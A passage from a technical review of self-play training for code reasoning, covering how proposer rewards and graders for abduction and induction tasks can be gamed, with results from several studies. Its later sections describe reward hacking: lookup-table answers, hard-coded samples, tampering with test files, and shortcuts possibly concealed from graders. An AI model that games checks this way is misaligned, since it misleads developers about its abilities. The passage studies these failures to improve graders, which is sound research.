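A sandbox can make results more repeatable too. If every run starts from an identical copy of the environment, leftover files from earlier runs can't affect the output, and every program uses the same versions of Python and its libraries. In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) train models on existing programming problems. They list mismatched execution environments as a source of reward errors, along with wrong tests and problems that can't be solved because they refer to a missing image. They advise developers to test every dataset together with its sandbox before training.

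### How much the filters remove

Filtering can remove much of the available material. Liu and Zhang kept 10,000 verified problems out of 26,000 (about 38 percent) from TACO, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. Li and colleagues obtained usable examples from about 56 percent of their code files. Neither figure measures how often programs are unrepeatable, because the first also reflects wrong tests and unsolvable problems, and the second also reflects files lost while a language model was rewriting them.

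While a proposer is still learning, the system can reject most of its proposals for a long time. *Reproducing absolute zero* trained a model with 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the one in the main experiments. It avoided the problems of arbitrary code by limiting the tasks to one family of arithmetic relations involving prime numbers. Even so, the model didn't learn to format its proposals until about step 180 of a run of roughly 200. When a proposal failed, the system gave the solver a task prepared in advance. The solver therefore probably learned little from the proposer's work for most of the run.

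Rejecting much of the material doesn't necessarily hurt the trained model. Zhao and colleagues compared a Code-R1 model trained on 2,000 LeetCode problems with one trained on those problems plus 10,000 from TACO. The first averaged 60.5 percent on three coding benchmarks and the second 61.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the models trained for different numbers of steps, but it suggests that six times as many problems made little difference.

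### What training loses

More importantly, the checks exclude whole kinds of program. A model trained only on tasks that pass gets no practice with programs that read files, communicate over a network, coordinate several processes or respond to the current time, all of which are common in everyday software. Scores on benchmarks of short, self-contained functions would barely reflect this gap.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of excluding programs that crash by adding a task in which the proposer wrote such a program and the solver had to predict the type of error. The task made no noticeable difference to later performance and needed more computation, so they dropped it. This suggests that rejecting programs that crash did little harm, at least to the abilities they measured.

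They call random programs important but leave them to future versions, because checking an answer is harder when the output varies. One of their own demonstrations shows this difficulty with a program that checks that a completed Sudoku board is valid, then blanks out 51 of its 81 cells at random. They gave a trained model the partly blank board and asked for the input, which amounts to solving the Sudoku. The model found a correct board.

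This program couldn't have entered the training tasks, since it imports `random` and two runs almost never agree. There are about 10²² ways to choose 51 cells out of 81. The system usually scores the model's answer by running the program on it and comparing the outputs. Here, that method would almost certainly reject the correct board because different cells would be blank.

Fixing the random choices in advance would make the program repeatable, so the usual comparison would work for this task. But in a deduction task, the solver would have to reproduce the random number generator's arithmetic to know which cells were blank. A more natural check for Sudoku accepts any valid board that agrees with the visible cells. Someone has to write that check specifically for Sudoku, as with the programming puzzles of Haluptzok and colleagues. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, by contrast, can use one comparison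 for every program it admits.

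## Grading an inferred input when many inputs are right

An abduction task asks for an input that produces a given output, and often several inputs do. The digit-replacement function from the earlier example returns 7 for [4, 1], [3, 0, 2, 4] and [2, 2, 0, 1]. Zhao and colleagues compare outputs because a program need not be bijective, so different inputs can share an output. If the system instead compared the solver's answer with the proposer's input, it would reject two of these three correct lists.

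### How many inputs are right

Different inputs very often produce the same output. There are 780 lists of one to four digits from 0 to 4, and the digit-replacement function returns 7 for exactly 100 of them. Infinitely many longer lists also return 7, because the function replaces each extra 3 with 0. If a perfect solver picked uniformly at random among the 100 short lists, a system that accepted only the proposer's list would mark it wrong 99 times in 100.

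In one published task, the solver had to find an input that makes a program return 1. The program takes a list of numbers and a target, calculates the list's running totals, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The model tried several inputs by hand and settled on the list [2, -1, 1] with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, so the program returns 1. The system accepted this answer even though the proposer had used a different input. By the model's own description of the program, [1, 1] with a target of 1 would also have worked, although the model had concluded that no simple example did. This kind of trial and error makes responses longer. Zhao and colleagues found that responses grew during training on all three task types, most of all in abduction.

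*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same rule to test models. Code Llama 34B, a language model, wrote the benchmark's 800 short Python functions and their inputs. One function removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end of the result. When GPT-4 was asked for an input that gives "xxxxaa", it answered "xxxxaae". The stored input was "xxxxaaee", but both are right, as is any string made of "xxxxaa", then at least one "e", then any number of "a"s. Later prompts state the rule explicitly. The *CodeCrash* (2025) prompt says that several answers may exist and asks for only one, and the *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) prompt asks for "one possible input".

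### When a blind guess succeeds

A task with many right answers isn't necessarily easy to guess. An example in the *CodeCrash* prompt joins two strings and asks for a pair that gives "banana". Seven pairs work, one for each place to split the word (counting empty strings), but a random pair of strings would almost never be one of them. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the share of plausible inputs that work. Let I be the set of inputs that a solver might try without understanding the program. If the solver picks evenly among them, its chance of success is

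q = (number of inputs i in I with p(i) = o) / (number of inputs in I)

For the digit-replacement function, q is 100/780, or about 13 percent, when the target is 7. When the target is 16, q is about 0.1 percent, because only [4, 4, 4, 4] works among the short lists. A function that always returns 5 has q = 1, so any answer passes. A function that returns True when the digit total is odd does so for 388 of the 780 lists, so a guess succeeds almost half the time.

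An input can be hard to guess even when the output is only True or False. As a demonstration, Zhao and colleagues turned a number puzzle into an abduction task. Of 2,352 candidate pairs, the program returns True only for (4, 13). If the target were False, all the other pairs would be right. A trained model answered (4, 13), but its published response lists the puzzle's conditions and then states the pair without deriving it. The puzzle is well known, so the model may have remembered the solution.

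The proposer sets the target by choosing an input, so common outputs become targets more often than rare ones. If the proposer and a guessing solver picked inputs the same way, the average chance of success would be the sum of P(o)² over all outputs o, where P(o) is the share of inputs that give o. For a program that returns False 99 percent of the time, the chance would be about 98 percent.

### What the proposer earns from guesses

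If the solver's eight attempts are independent guesses, the formula given earlier puts the proposer's average reward at (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸:

| Program | Target | Share of inputs that work | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Tests whether the digit total is odd | True | 49.7% | 0.50 |
| Returns the digit total | 7 | 12.8% | 0.54 |
| Returns the digit total | 16 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

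The constant function earns nothing because s = 1, so the reward discourages the most obvious kind of empty task. The half-true function earns about 0.5 from guesses alone. These averages are probably a little high, because a model tends to repeat certain inputs, such as [1, 2, 3]. If all eight guesses are the same, they all succeed or all fail, and the proposer earns nothing either way.

A solver that understands the half-true function doesn't need luck. It can answer [1], which gives 3, and succeed every time, which brings the proposer's reward down to 0. Guessing matters more when the solver understands a program only some of the time. If it works out the answer in a fraction a of its attempts and guesses in the rest, its expected solve rate is

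s = a + (1 − a)q

With a = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the solver succeeds in 60 percent of attempts, and two thirds of those successes are guesses. Every success earns the same reward, so training also reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before a lucky guess. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), which studies a similar training loop for predicting outputs, found correct answers with wrong reasoning in its own training data.

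A different reward could favor half-true functions even more. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained the Absolute Zero Reasoner with a proposer reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. With this formula, guesses at a half-true function would give the proposer an average reward of about 0.73, more than guesses at any other program. Final validation accuracy was 2 percent lower than with the original reward. Chae and colleagues didn't report whether guessable tasks had become more common, so the drop may have another cause.

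### Answers that the solver can't find

At the other extreme are programs that scramble their input so thoroughly that the solver can't work backwards. The list of forbidden modules excludes ready-made hash functions, but a proposer can write something similar with ordinary arithmetic:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(50):
        x = (x**3 + 7) % 10007
    return x
```

Each round rearranges the numbers from 0 to 10,006, so every output comes from exactly one input in that range. A solver that can't run code would have to undo 50 rounds by hand, and a guess has one chance in 10,007. All eight attempts will almost certainly fail, and the proposer gets no reward. The triple still enters the buffer, so the solver may get it again later.

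A small change to the program greatly increases the proposer's reward. If the last line is `return x % 4 == 0` and the target is True, 2,502 of the 10,007 inputs work. A solver that can only guess succeeds a quarter of the time, which gives the proposer a reward of about 0.65, close to the maximum. The earlier program that picked one of four values at random led to the same reward, but running it twice usually revealed the randomness. This program passes that check because it returns the same value on every run.

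*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes a similar argument about challengers that set programming tasks for a solver. A challenger that can edit the tests could make one fail at random with whatever probability maximizes its reward. It could also make the result repeatable by deriving the random number from a hash of the current code. Either way, it would control the solve rate without teaching the solver anything useful.

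These tasks are hard only for a solver that can't run programs. With an interpreter, a solver could try all 10,007 inputs in seconds. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), the language model GLM 5.2, running in the coding agent OpenCode, solved each of the 1,600 CRUXEval tasks within five minutes. Half of those tasks ask for an input. Abduction therefore trains or measures reasoning about code only if the solver can't execute the code.

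### Answers left in the program

Some proposals contain their own answer. Suppose the proposer writes `example = [3, 0, 2, 4]` above the digit-replacement function, and the task is to find an input that gives 7. The solver can copy the list, and the system will accept it. Some global variables, which a program defines outside its functions, revealed answers this way in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem as most common in "input induction", by which they presumably mean abduction.

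Performance on the self-play tasks dropped when they removed these variables. They suggest that the proposer learned poorly because it was rewarded for programs that the system had altered after the proposer wrote them. They also argue that a solver may benefit from reasoning towards an answer it can already see. They kept the variables, except in the seed programs.

The drop is weak evidence for keeping visible answers. Removing them makes the self-play tasks harder, so scores on those tasks would probably fall even if the model were learning to reason just as well. Scores on separate benchmarks would be more informative, but Zhao and colleagues don't report any for this comparison. The proposer's reward limits the problem somewhat, because the proposer earns nothing for a leak that the solver notices every time (s = 1).

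*G-Zero* (2026) takes the opposite approach, mostly on open-ended tasks such as writing and advice. Its proposer adds a hint to each question, and the system measures how much the hint changes the response. The system trains only on the half of the examples where the hint changes the response least, on the hypothesis that a hint with a very large effect often contains the solution.

### Composed functions that add nothing

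The discarded variant that required new programs to build on stored ones produced another kind of empty task. A coin toss decided whether each abduction or deduction proposal had to be composite. The programs supplied for a composite were never composites themselves, and a filter rejected any composite that didn't use all of them. A function that only returned g(x), where g was a stored program, passed the filter because it used g.

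Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe a general tendency to propose trivial problems like f(x) = x. They cite Zhao and colleagues, who reported it only for this discarded variant.

Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising the proposer when the results are the same, but they left this for future work. This check would catch a function that returns g(x), but not one that returns g(x) + 1, which is hardly more difficult. Suppose the new program calculates h(g(x)), where h is whatever the proposer adds. Every input that gives the right value of g still gives the right final output, so adding h can't make a blind guess less likely to succeed, though it may make the program harder to understand. The set of right inputs stays the same if h never merges two values, as when it adds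 1, but can grow if h does merge values. For example, testing whether the digit total is odd raises the number of right lists from 100 to 388.

### Filtering and measuring empty tasks

Benchmark builders mostly use simple filters. Gu and colleagues required each function to use all its arguments, which excludes a function that ignores its input but not one that returns `len(xs) >= 0`, which is always True. They also limited the arithmetic so that a good programmer could solve each problem without writing anything down, which would exclude the scrambling program above. *TREAT* (2025) removes functions that take no parameters or return uninformative values such as Python's `None`. Neither benchmark's published filters limit the share of inputs that work.

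Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can learn from tasks like those in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They train a model on the tasks and add up, over the training text, how much better the finished model predicts each word or symbol than it did on first reading. Very easy tasks score low because they contain little to learn, and impossible ones score low because the model can't find a pattern. Abduction and deduction tasks scored substantially lower than induction tasks, and during self-play the scores fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues caution that the measure is new and not yet widely validated. The average for abduction tasks also doesn't show how many were guessable or impossible.

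Other researchers have changed the proposer's reward. Zhao and colleagues tried variety bonuses without success, including one that was larger for inputs and outputs that had rarely appeared before. That bonus should have discouraged common targets such as True. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains models on mathematical optimisation problems, includes a reward for how informative a problem's structure is. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) rewards a program generator according to how much a second model improves at predicting program outputs. This should give little reward for programs whose outputs are constant or unpredictable.

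*CompassPlay* (2026) tests such a change in the Absolute Zero setup. The motivation is that 1 − s gives the same reward for any two tasks with the same solve rate, even if one teaches more. The new reward compares two gradients, the directions in which training would change the model. One comes from the proposed task and the other from 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two point in similar directions. Over three runs of each method, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with the original reward. On CRUXEval's input-prediction tasks, which correspond to abduction, the gain was only 0.45 points.

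*CompassPlay* scores the solver on an abduction task by running the program, but it calculates the gradient using the proposer's own input as the answer. If a function returns true for half its inputs, the gradient points towards one arbitrary input among many right ones. This gradient probably has little to do with solving mathematics problems, so the reward may be low, as it should be. But a good task with many right inputs could lose reward for the same reason.

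A training system could also estimate q directly by showing the model only the function's name and parameters, asking for some inputs, and running the program on them. If those blind inputs reach the target about as often as the solver's inputs do, the solver's understanding of the program is contributing little. This would be true of the constant function and the scrambled test for multiples of 4, so a reward based on the difference between the two rates would be small for both. The estimate would need more than eight attempts per task, because with eight, a true solve rate of 25 percent typically produces a measured rate that is off by about 15 percentage points.

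## Grading an inferred program when a list of cases would pass

The examples in an induction task can never settle which program produced them. Any finite set of them fits infinitely many programs that differ on other inputs, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out. In the digit-replacement task, for instance, this program reproduces all five pairs that the solver sees:

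```python
def f(xs):
    known = {(0,): 2, (1, 2, 3): 4, (4, 1): 7,
             (2, 1, 0): 6, (3, 0, 2, 4): 7}
    return known.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

This program is a lookup table that stores the five visible lists with their outputs and returns 0 for every other list. On [1, 1, 1], one of the five hidden inputs, it returns 0, while the reference program returns 9. If the final 0 is replaced with any other number, the program still fits the visible pairs. No single number passes all five hidden pairs, because their outputs are 9, 7, 5, 10 and 10. The best choice is 10, which gets two right.

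A lookup table fits a list of input-output pairs even when the rule behind them is obvious to a person. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) gives the example of pairs produced by splitting numbers into prime factors. A lookup table fits these pairs but fails on any number outside the list, such as 9 or 100. Other wrong programs, such as one that returns a number's divisors instead of its prime factors, are harder to catch because they are right on many unlisted inputs.

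### What hidden cases catch

Zhao and colleagues use the hidden half of the pairs to guard against lookup tables, and accept a program only if every output matches. The solver's prompt mentions the hidden inputs and suggests checking the program against each visible pair and revising it if needed. A good fit to the visible pairs is weak evidence that the program is correct, because the solver wrote it to fit them.

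The all-or-nothing rule also keeps lookup tables from earning partial credit. If the reward were the share of the ten pairs that a program matched, the lookup table above would earn 0.5, and the version that returns 10 by default would earn 0.7. Under the actual rule, both count as wrong and earn −0.5.

How well hidden cases catch a near miss depends on how often it is right. Suppose a wrong program agrees with the reference on a share a of possible inputs, and the system draws h hidden inputs independently from them. The chance that the wrong program passes is then

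aʰ

With a = 0.9 and h = 5, the chance that the wrong program passes all five hidden cases is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With 50 hidden cases, it falls to 0.005. Getting the chance below 5 percent takes 29 cases. A program that agrees on 99 percent of inputs passes 50 hidden cases about 61 percent of the time.

The system could easily compute expected outputs for more hidden cases, because it already has the reference program and can run it on any input, but finding suitable inputs is difficult.

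### Inputs chosen by the proposer

The calculation assumes a random sample. Some research on program induction uses one. For example, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) draws each program's example inputs and test input from the same distribution. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, by contrast, the proposer reads the program and then writes all ten inputs, visible and hidden, in a single response.

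Deliberately chosen test inputs can work better than randomly sampled ones. The program `sorted(xs)[-2]` gives the second largest distinct value for about 98.5 percent of random three-number lists, so it would pass five random tests about 93 percent of the time. A proposer that tries repeated values could expose the error with one list. The prompt calls for inputs that differ from one another and cover the whole input space, but nothing checks whether they do.

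In the digit-replacement task, whether a wrong program passes can depend on one or two of the test inputs the proposer chose. Suppose a solver infers the right table but writes `sum(table[x] for x in set(xs))`, which counts each repeated digit only once. No visible list contains a repeated digit, so the program fits all five visible pairs. It agrees with the reference on 308 of the 780 lists of one to four digits, or 39 percent, so it would pass five random hidden cases only about 1 percent of the time. In the published task, it fails on [1, 1, 1] and [2, 2, 0, 1] and passes the other three hidden cases. If the proposer had written ten lists without repeats, the program would have passed every case.

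This risk is probably greater when the same model is both proposer and solver. If the model tends to overlook repeated values, it may leave them out of the inputs it proposes and mishandle them when solving. The hidden cases would then miss the mistakes that the solver is most likely to make.

The proposer's reward could also distort the choice. It is highest when the solver succeeds only occasionally, and the proposer can make success less frequent by leaving the examples ambiguous. If the visible pairs show only that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4, the program might double its input or square it. A hidden input of 3 distinguishes the two rules, but the solver can't tell which is right. If it guesses each rule half the time, its success rate s is about 0.5, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.5 for a task that teaches nothing. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

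The same ambiguity makes rejections hard to interpret. A solver that answers "double it" has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but the system marks it wrong because the reference program squares its input. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* deals with ambiguity by letting the solver ask for more examples. The method uses a language model to judge which programs are plausible, then chooses the inputs expected to best distinguish the right one. On CodeARC, a benchmark for this kind of task, it raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. A proposer could likewise choose visible inputs that rule out as many plausible alternatives as possible.

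### A message that nothing checks

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity with a message from the proposer to the solver. In the example of doubling and squaring, the word "square" would be enough. The message can be a description of the program, a coding question or any other text. The prompt tells the proposer not to include the program itself, but the system does not enforce this or any other constraint on the message.

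Of the two published messages, the one for the digit-replacement task adds nothing that the solver couldn't see from the examples. The other gives the whole rule for its task: sort the list, multiply the element at index i by n − i, where n is the length of the list, and add up the results.

The second message turns the task into ordinary programming from a description, and the five visible pairs add little information. Three of them have the same four numbers as input, in different orders, and 20 as output. The solver's published response suggests that it relied on the message. It first miscalculated the result for [1, 2, 3, 4] as 10 and suspected that the given outputs were wrong, but then wrote a correct program. It finally gave 13 as the "corrected" output for [1, 2, 2, 3], although its own program returns 17. So an induction task can train a model to infer a rule or merely to translate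 one into code, depending on what the proposer writes.

A message can also be false. A misleading message that causes seven failures in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, the same reward as an accurate message for an equally difficult problem. If the message conflicts with a visible pair, the solver may notice. If the conflict appears only on a hidden input, the solver can't see it and will fail by following the message, just as it would with a full problem statement that doesn't match its program. If a message instead listed all ten outputs, a lookup table would pass.

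### Answers that list the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies what models do when the grader checks only the examples in the prompt. Its tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of logic problems about trains. Each task describes several trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. The instructions also require the rule to capture a pattern in the trains' attributes.

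In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper answer is:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a red car C. But the answer `eastbound(train0).` also labels both trains correctly. A grader that checks only the labels accepts this answer, even though it is the logical equivalent of a lookup table.

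Helff and colleagues detect such answers by checking the model's answer a second time on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer that names train0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one.

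The shortcuts took two forms. Some answers listed the eastbound trains by name. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, along the lines of "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1". The second form is harder to spot by eye, and Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed models to conceal the shortcut. The renaming test can't show whether this happened, because it checks only the answer.

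Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 50 at each of 20 difficulty levels. Across all models, Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. For GPT-5-mini, they report none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The figures below come from their results table, which differs from some of these counts by one.

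| Model | Proper rules, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5-nano would wrongly rank above GPT-5 on the hardest tasks. A grader that checked only the labels would give GPT-5-nano about 77 percent and GPT-5 about 50 percent, although GPT-5-nano found a proper rule in only 3 percent of cases. The table also shows that with more reasoning, GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts but found more than five times as many proper rules.

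Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The eight other models they tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none. This comparison is suggestive, but GPT-5-nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and two OLMo-3 models took none despite this kind of training. OpenAI's training methods are also partly presumed. OLMo-3.1 is more informative because it had the same reinforcement learning as OLMo-3 32B for longer, and it took 13 shortcuts while the earlier model took none.

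The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. One earned its reward from the original task and the other from the renamed copy. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, ending about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Since the runs differed only in the grader, the original task's weaker grader very likely caused the shortcuts, but one run of each kind on a fairly small model doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

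### How far the result carries over

The experiment covers one domain, and its answers are logic programs, not Python. More importantly, its weaker grader has no hidden cases like those in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. A list of known trains would fail if the grader added a new train, just as the lookup table fails on [1, 1, 1]. The results therefore show what hidden cases protect against, but give little evidence of how often shortcuts pass them.

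Renaming can't simply replace hidden cases in Python tasks. It works for trains because their names carry no meaning, but in the digit-replacement task, changing every 1 to a 2 changes the correct output. Renaming would work for some functions, such as one that returns the most common item in a list. However, a proposer's programs often depend on the actual values.

Renaming also misses some lists. An answer could identify each eastbound train by its full description, for example "three cars, the second one blue and short". The colours and lengths don't change, so this answer would still pass after the renaming even though it captures no general pattern. Near misses would pass too, because the renamed task contains the same examples in every other respect. Testing on new trains would catch many of these answers, which suggests that the two checks work best together where both are possible.

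### Hard-coded answers to programming problems

Other studies have found similar shortcuts in programming tasks that come with a written problem statement. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic programming problems. In a manual check of 700 of its answers to competition problems, 56 contained hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and another four returned a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Of these 60 answers, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm.

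The hard-coding may still reflect how the model was trained. Of the 700 answers, 134 failed, and the 59 hard-coded ones make up 44 percent of those failures. The model seems to fall back on the samples when it can't solve a problem, much as GPT-5-nano fell back on naming trains. In training, the model was rewarded for the share of tests its program passed, so a program could get partial credit for hard-coding any samples that were among the tests.

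Shortcuts can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic game in which a model could earn the reward honestly or by changing the test file or the problem. The models had first learned from example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. The researchers then gave the models HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest.

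Some answers that passed the visible tests copied values from the tests or returned fixed values that wouldn't generalise. Their share of the passing answers rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The game had rewarded tampering with files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that. The percentages depend on judgements by another language model, GPT-5-nano, whose agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

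Khalifa and colleagues used a separate judge because hidden tests alone can't identify a shortcut. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake, as the digit-replacement program that ignored repeats did. Either kind of program is wrong, so the distinction doesn't affect scoring, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether training is teaching a model to look for rules or to exploit the grader.

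Developers can also test the grader before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, which means feeding it many generated answers to look for wrong ones that it accepts. For induction tasks, a simple version would submit a lookup table of each task's visible pairs as the solver's answer. If the table passes, that task's hidden cases test nothing beyond the visible pairs.

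## What models trained on executed tasks have gained

Models trained on the Absolute Zero Reasoner's tasks get better at problems that people wrote, even though lucky guesses, leaked answers and unchecked messages can all enter those tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained six models for 500 steps with the same settings and compared each with its untrained starting model on nine benchmarks. Three benchmarks test coding. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short Python functions, and LiveCodeBench collects competition problems. The other six test mathematics, including the 500 problems of MATH500 and two years of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average. All models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, so repeating a test gives the same result.

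The 7B coder model gained 5.0 points in coding, from 56.6 to 61.6 percent, and 15.2 points in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1 percent. Most of the coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. The MBPP+ score barely changed. The general 7B model gained 3.2 points in coding and 10.9 in mathematics, although its HumanEval+ score fell by 1.9.

The mathematics gain is surprising because every training task is a Python program. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the results of six models that other researchers trained on coding problems chosen by people. Those models gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The comparison is a little unfair because four of the six started from models already trained to follow instructions. One of those starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so there was less left to gain. The other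 two started from the same coder model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner and trained on 22,000 coding problems, but they gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with the Absolute Zero Reasoner's 15.2.

### Gains by model size

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
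| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The paper gives the 7B coder model's overall gain as 10.2 points in the text and 10.5 in a results table, though the averages in that table give 10.2. The 14B model's gain is likewise given as 13.2 in one place and 13.5 in the other.

Larger models gained more overall, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but the whole trend comes from mathematics. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 in coding. The 14B model also started lower in mathematics than the 7B model, which left it more room to improve.

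Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall, less than the 4.5 it had gained from training on 8,500 mathematics problems written by people. The benefit seems to depend heavily on what the starting model can already do, and Llama-3.1-8B could do very little of this mathematics.

### Which parts of the system matter

Zhao and colleagues retrained the general 7B model, not the coder model, changing one part at a time to see what each part contributes.

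| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Only the solver role trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training only on output prediction produced half of the full system's 7.0-point gain, and training only the solver produced 80 percent of it. When only the solver was trained, the model still wrote new tasks at every step but received no reward for writing good ones. Practice on executed tasks therefore produced most of the improvement without the proposer's reward and its odd incentives. The five trained versions differ almost entirely in mathematics, since their coding scores are all within 1.0 point of each other.

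### What a single run can support

Each AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points. The coder model's gains of 13.3 and 6.7 points on the two AIME benchmarks therefore represent four and two more problems solved. One more correct AIME answer raises the mathematics average by 0.56 points and the overall score by 0.28, so the 1.4-point gap between the full system and solver-only training is equivalent to five AIME problems.

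Some comparisons with other models are even closer. The coder model beat the best Code-R1 model by 0.3 points in coding, equivalent to fewer than two of HumanEval+'s 164 problems.

The main gain in mathematics is much more certain. On MATH500, the coder model's score rose from 54.0 to 72.6 percent, or 93 more problems out of 500. With only 500 problems, each score is uncertain by about two percentage points.

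A larger benchmark doesn't remove the randomness of training, though. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number used to generate a computer's random choices, can produce noticeably different models. Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable but doesn't reduce this variation. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published 7B coder result comes from a single seed, and that Zhao and colleagues picked the best saved version of the model by its scores on the evaluation benchmarks. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the gain. *GASP* also reports that the run lasted 350 steps, not the 500 listed in the original paper's settings.

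They tested the released model themselves on 216 LiveCodeBench questions, sampling 100 answers to each. The average chance that a single answer was right rose from 13.55 percent for the starting model to 17.49 percent for the released one. They also trained the same starting model on 601 real LiveCodeBench problems from an earlier period, and it reached 18.91 percent, averaged over three seeds. Training on self-made tasks therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain from training on real ones. The 216 questions fall within the period that Zhao and colleagues used for their own evaluation, so this test only partly avoids the selection problem.

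### Better odds or new abilities

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose training raises q from 0.05 to 0.5 on some problem. Pass@1 rises tenfold, but pass@100 was already above 99 percent before training. To raise pass@100, training would have to improve the model on problems it almost never solved at the start.

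Chae and colleagues applied this test to the 3B and 7B coder models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. The trained models did better than the starting models at small k but worse at large k, although the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. Jana and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern, with the trained model's lead shrinking from 3.9 points for one attempt to 1.5 for twenty. Training seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

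Chae and colleagues also argue in theory that the system cannot go beyond its starting model, because training only reinforces answers that the model produces, and an answer with zero probability never appears. But language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so the argument rules out very little if taken literally. It is stronger for answers so rare that they never appear during training, but practice on easier tasks could make those answers more likely even if the model has never produced them.

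In a method by Jana and colleagues, the proposer sees a hard contest problem, writes an easier version, and then writes a harder version of the easy one without seeing the original. The targets were 146 problems that the starting model and several conventionally trained models had failed in 100 attempts at every saved checkpoint. Over three runs, models trained this way solved 11 of them at least once.

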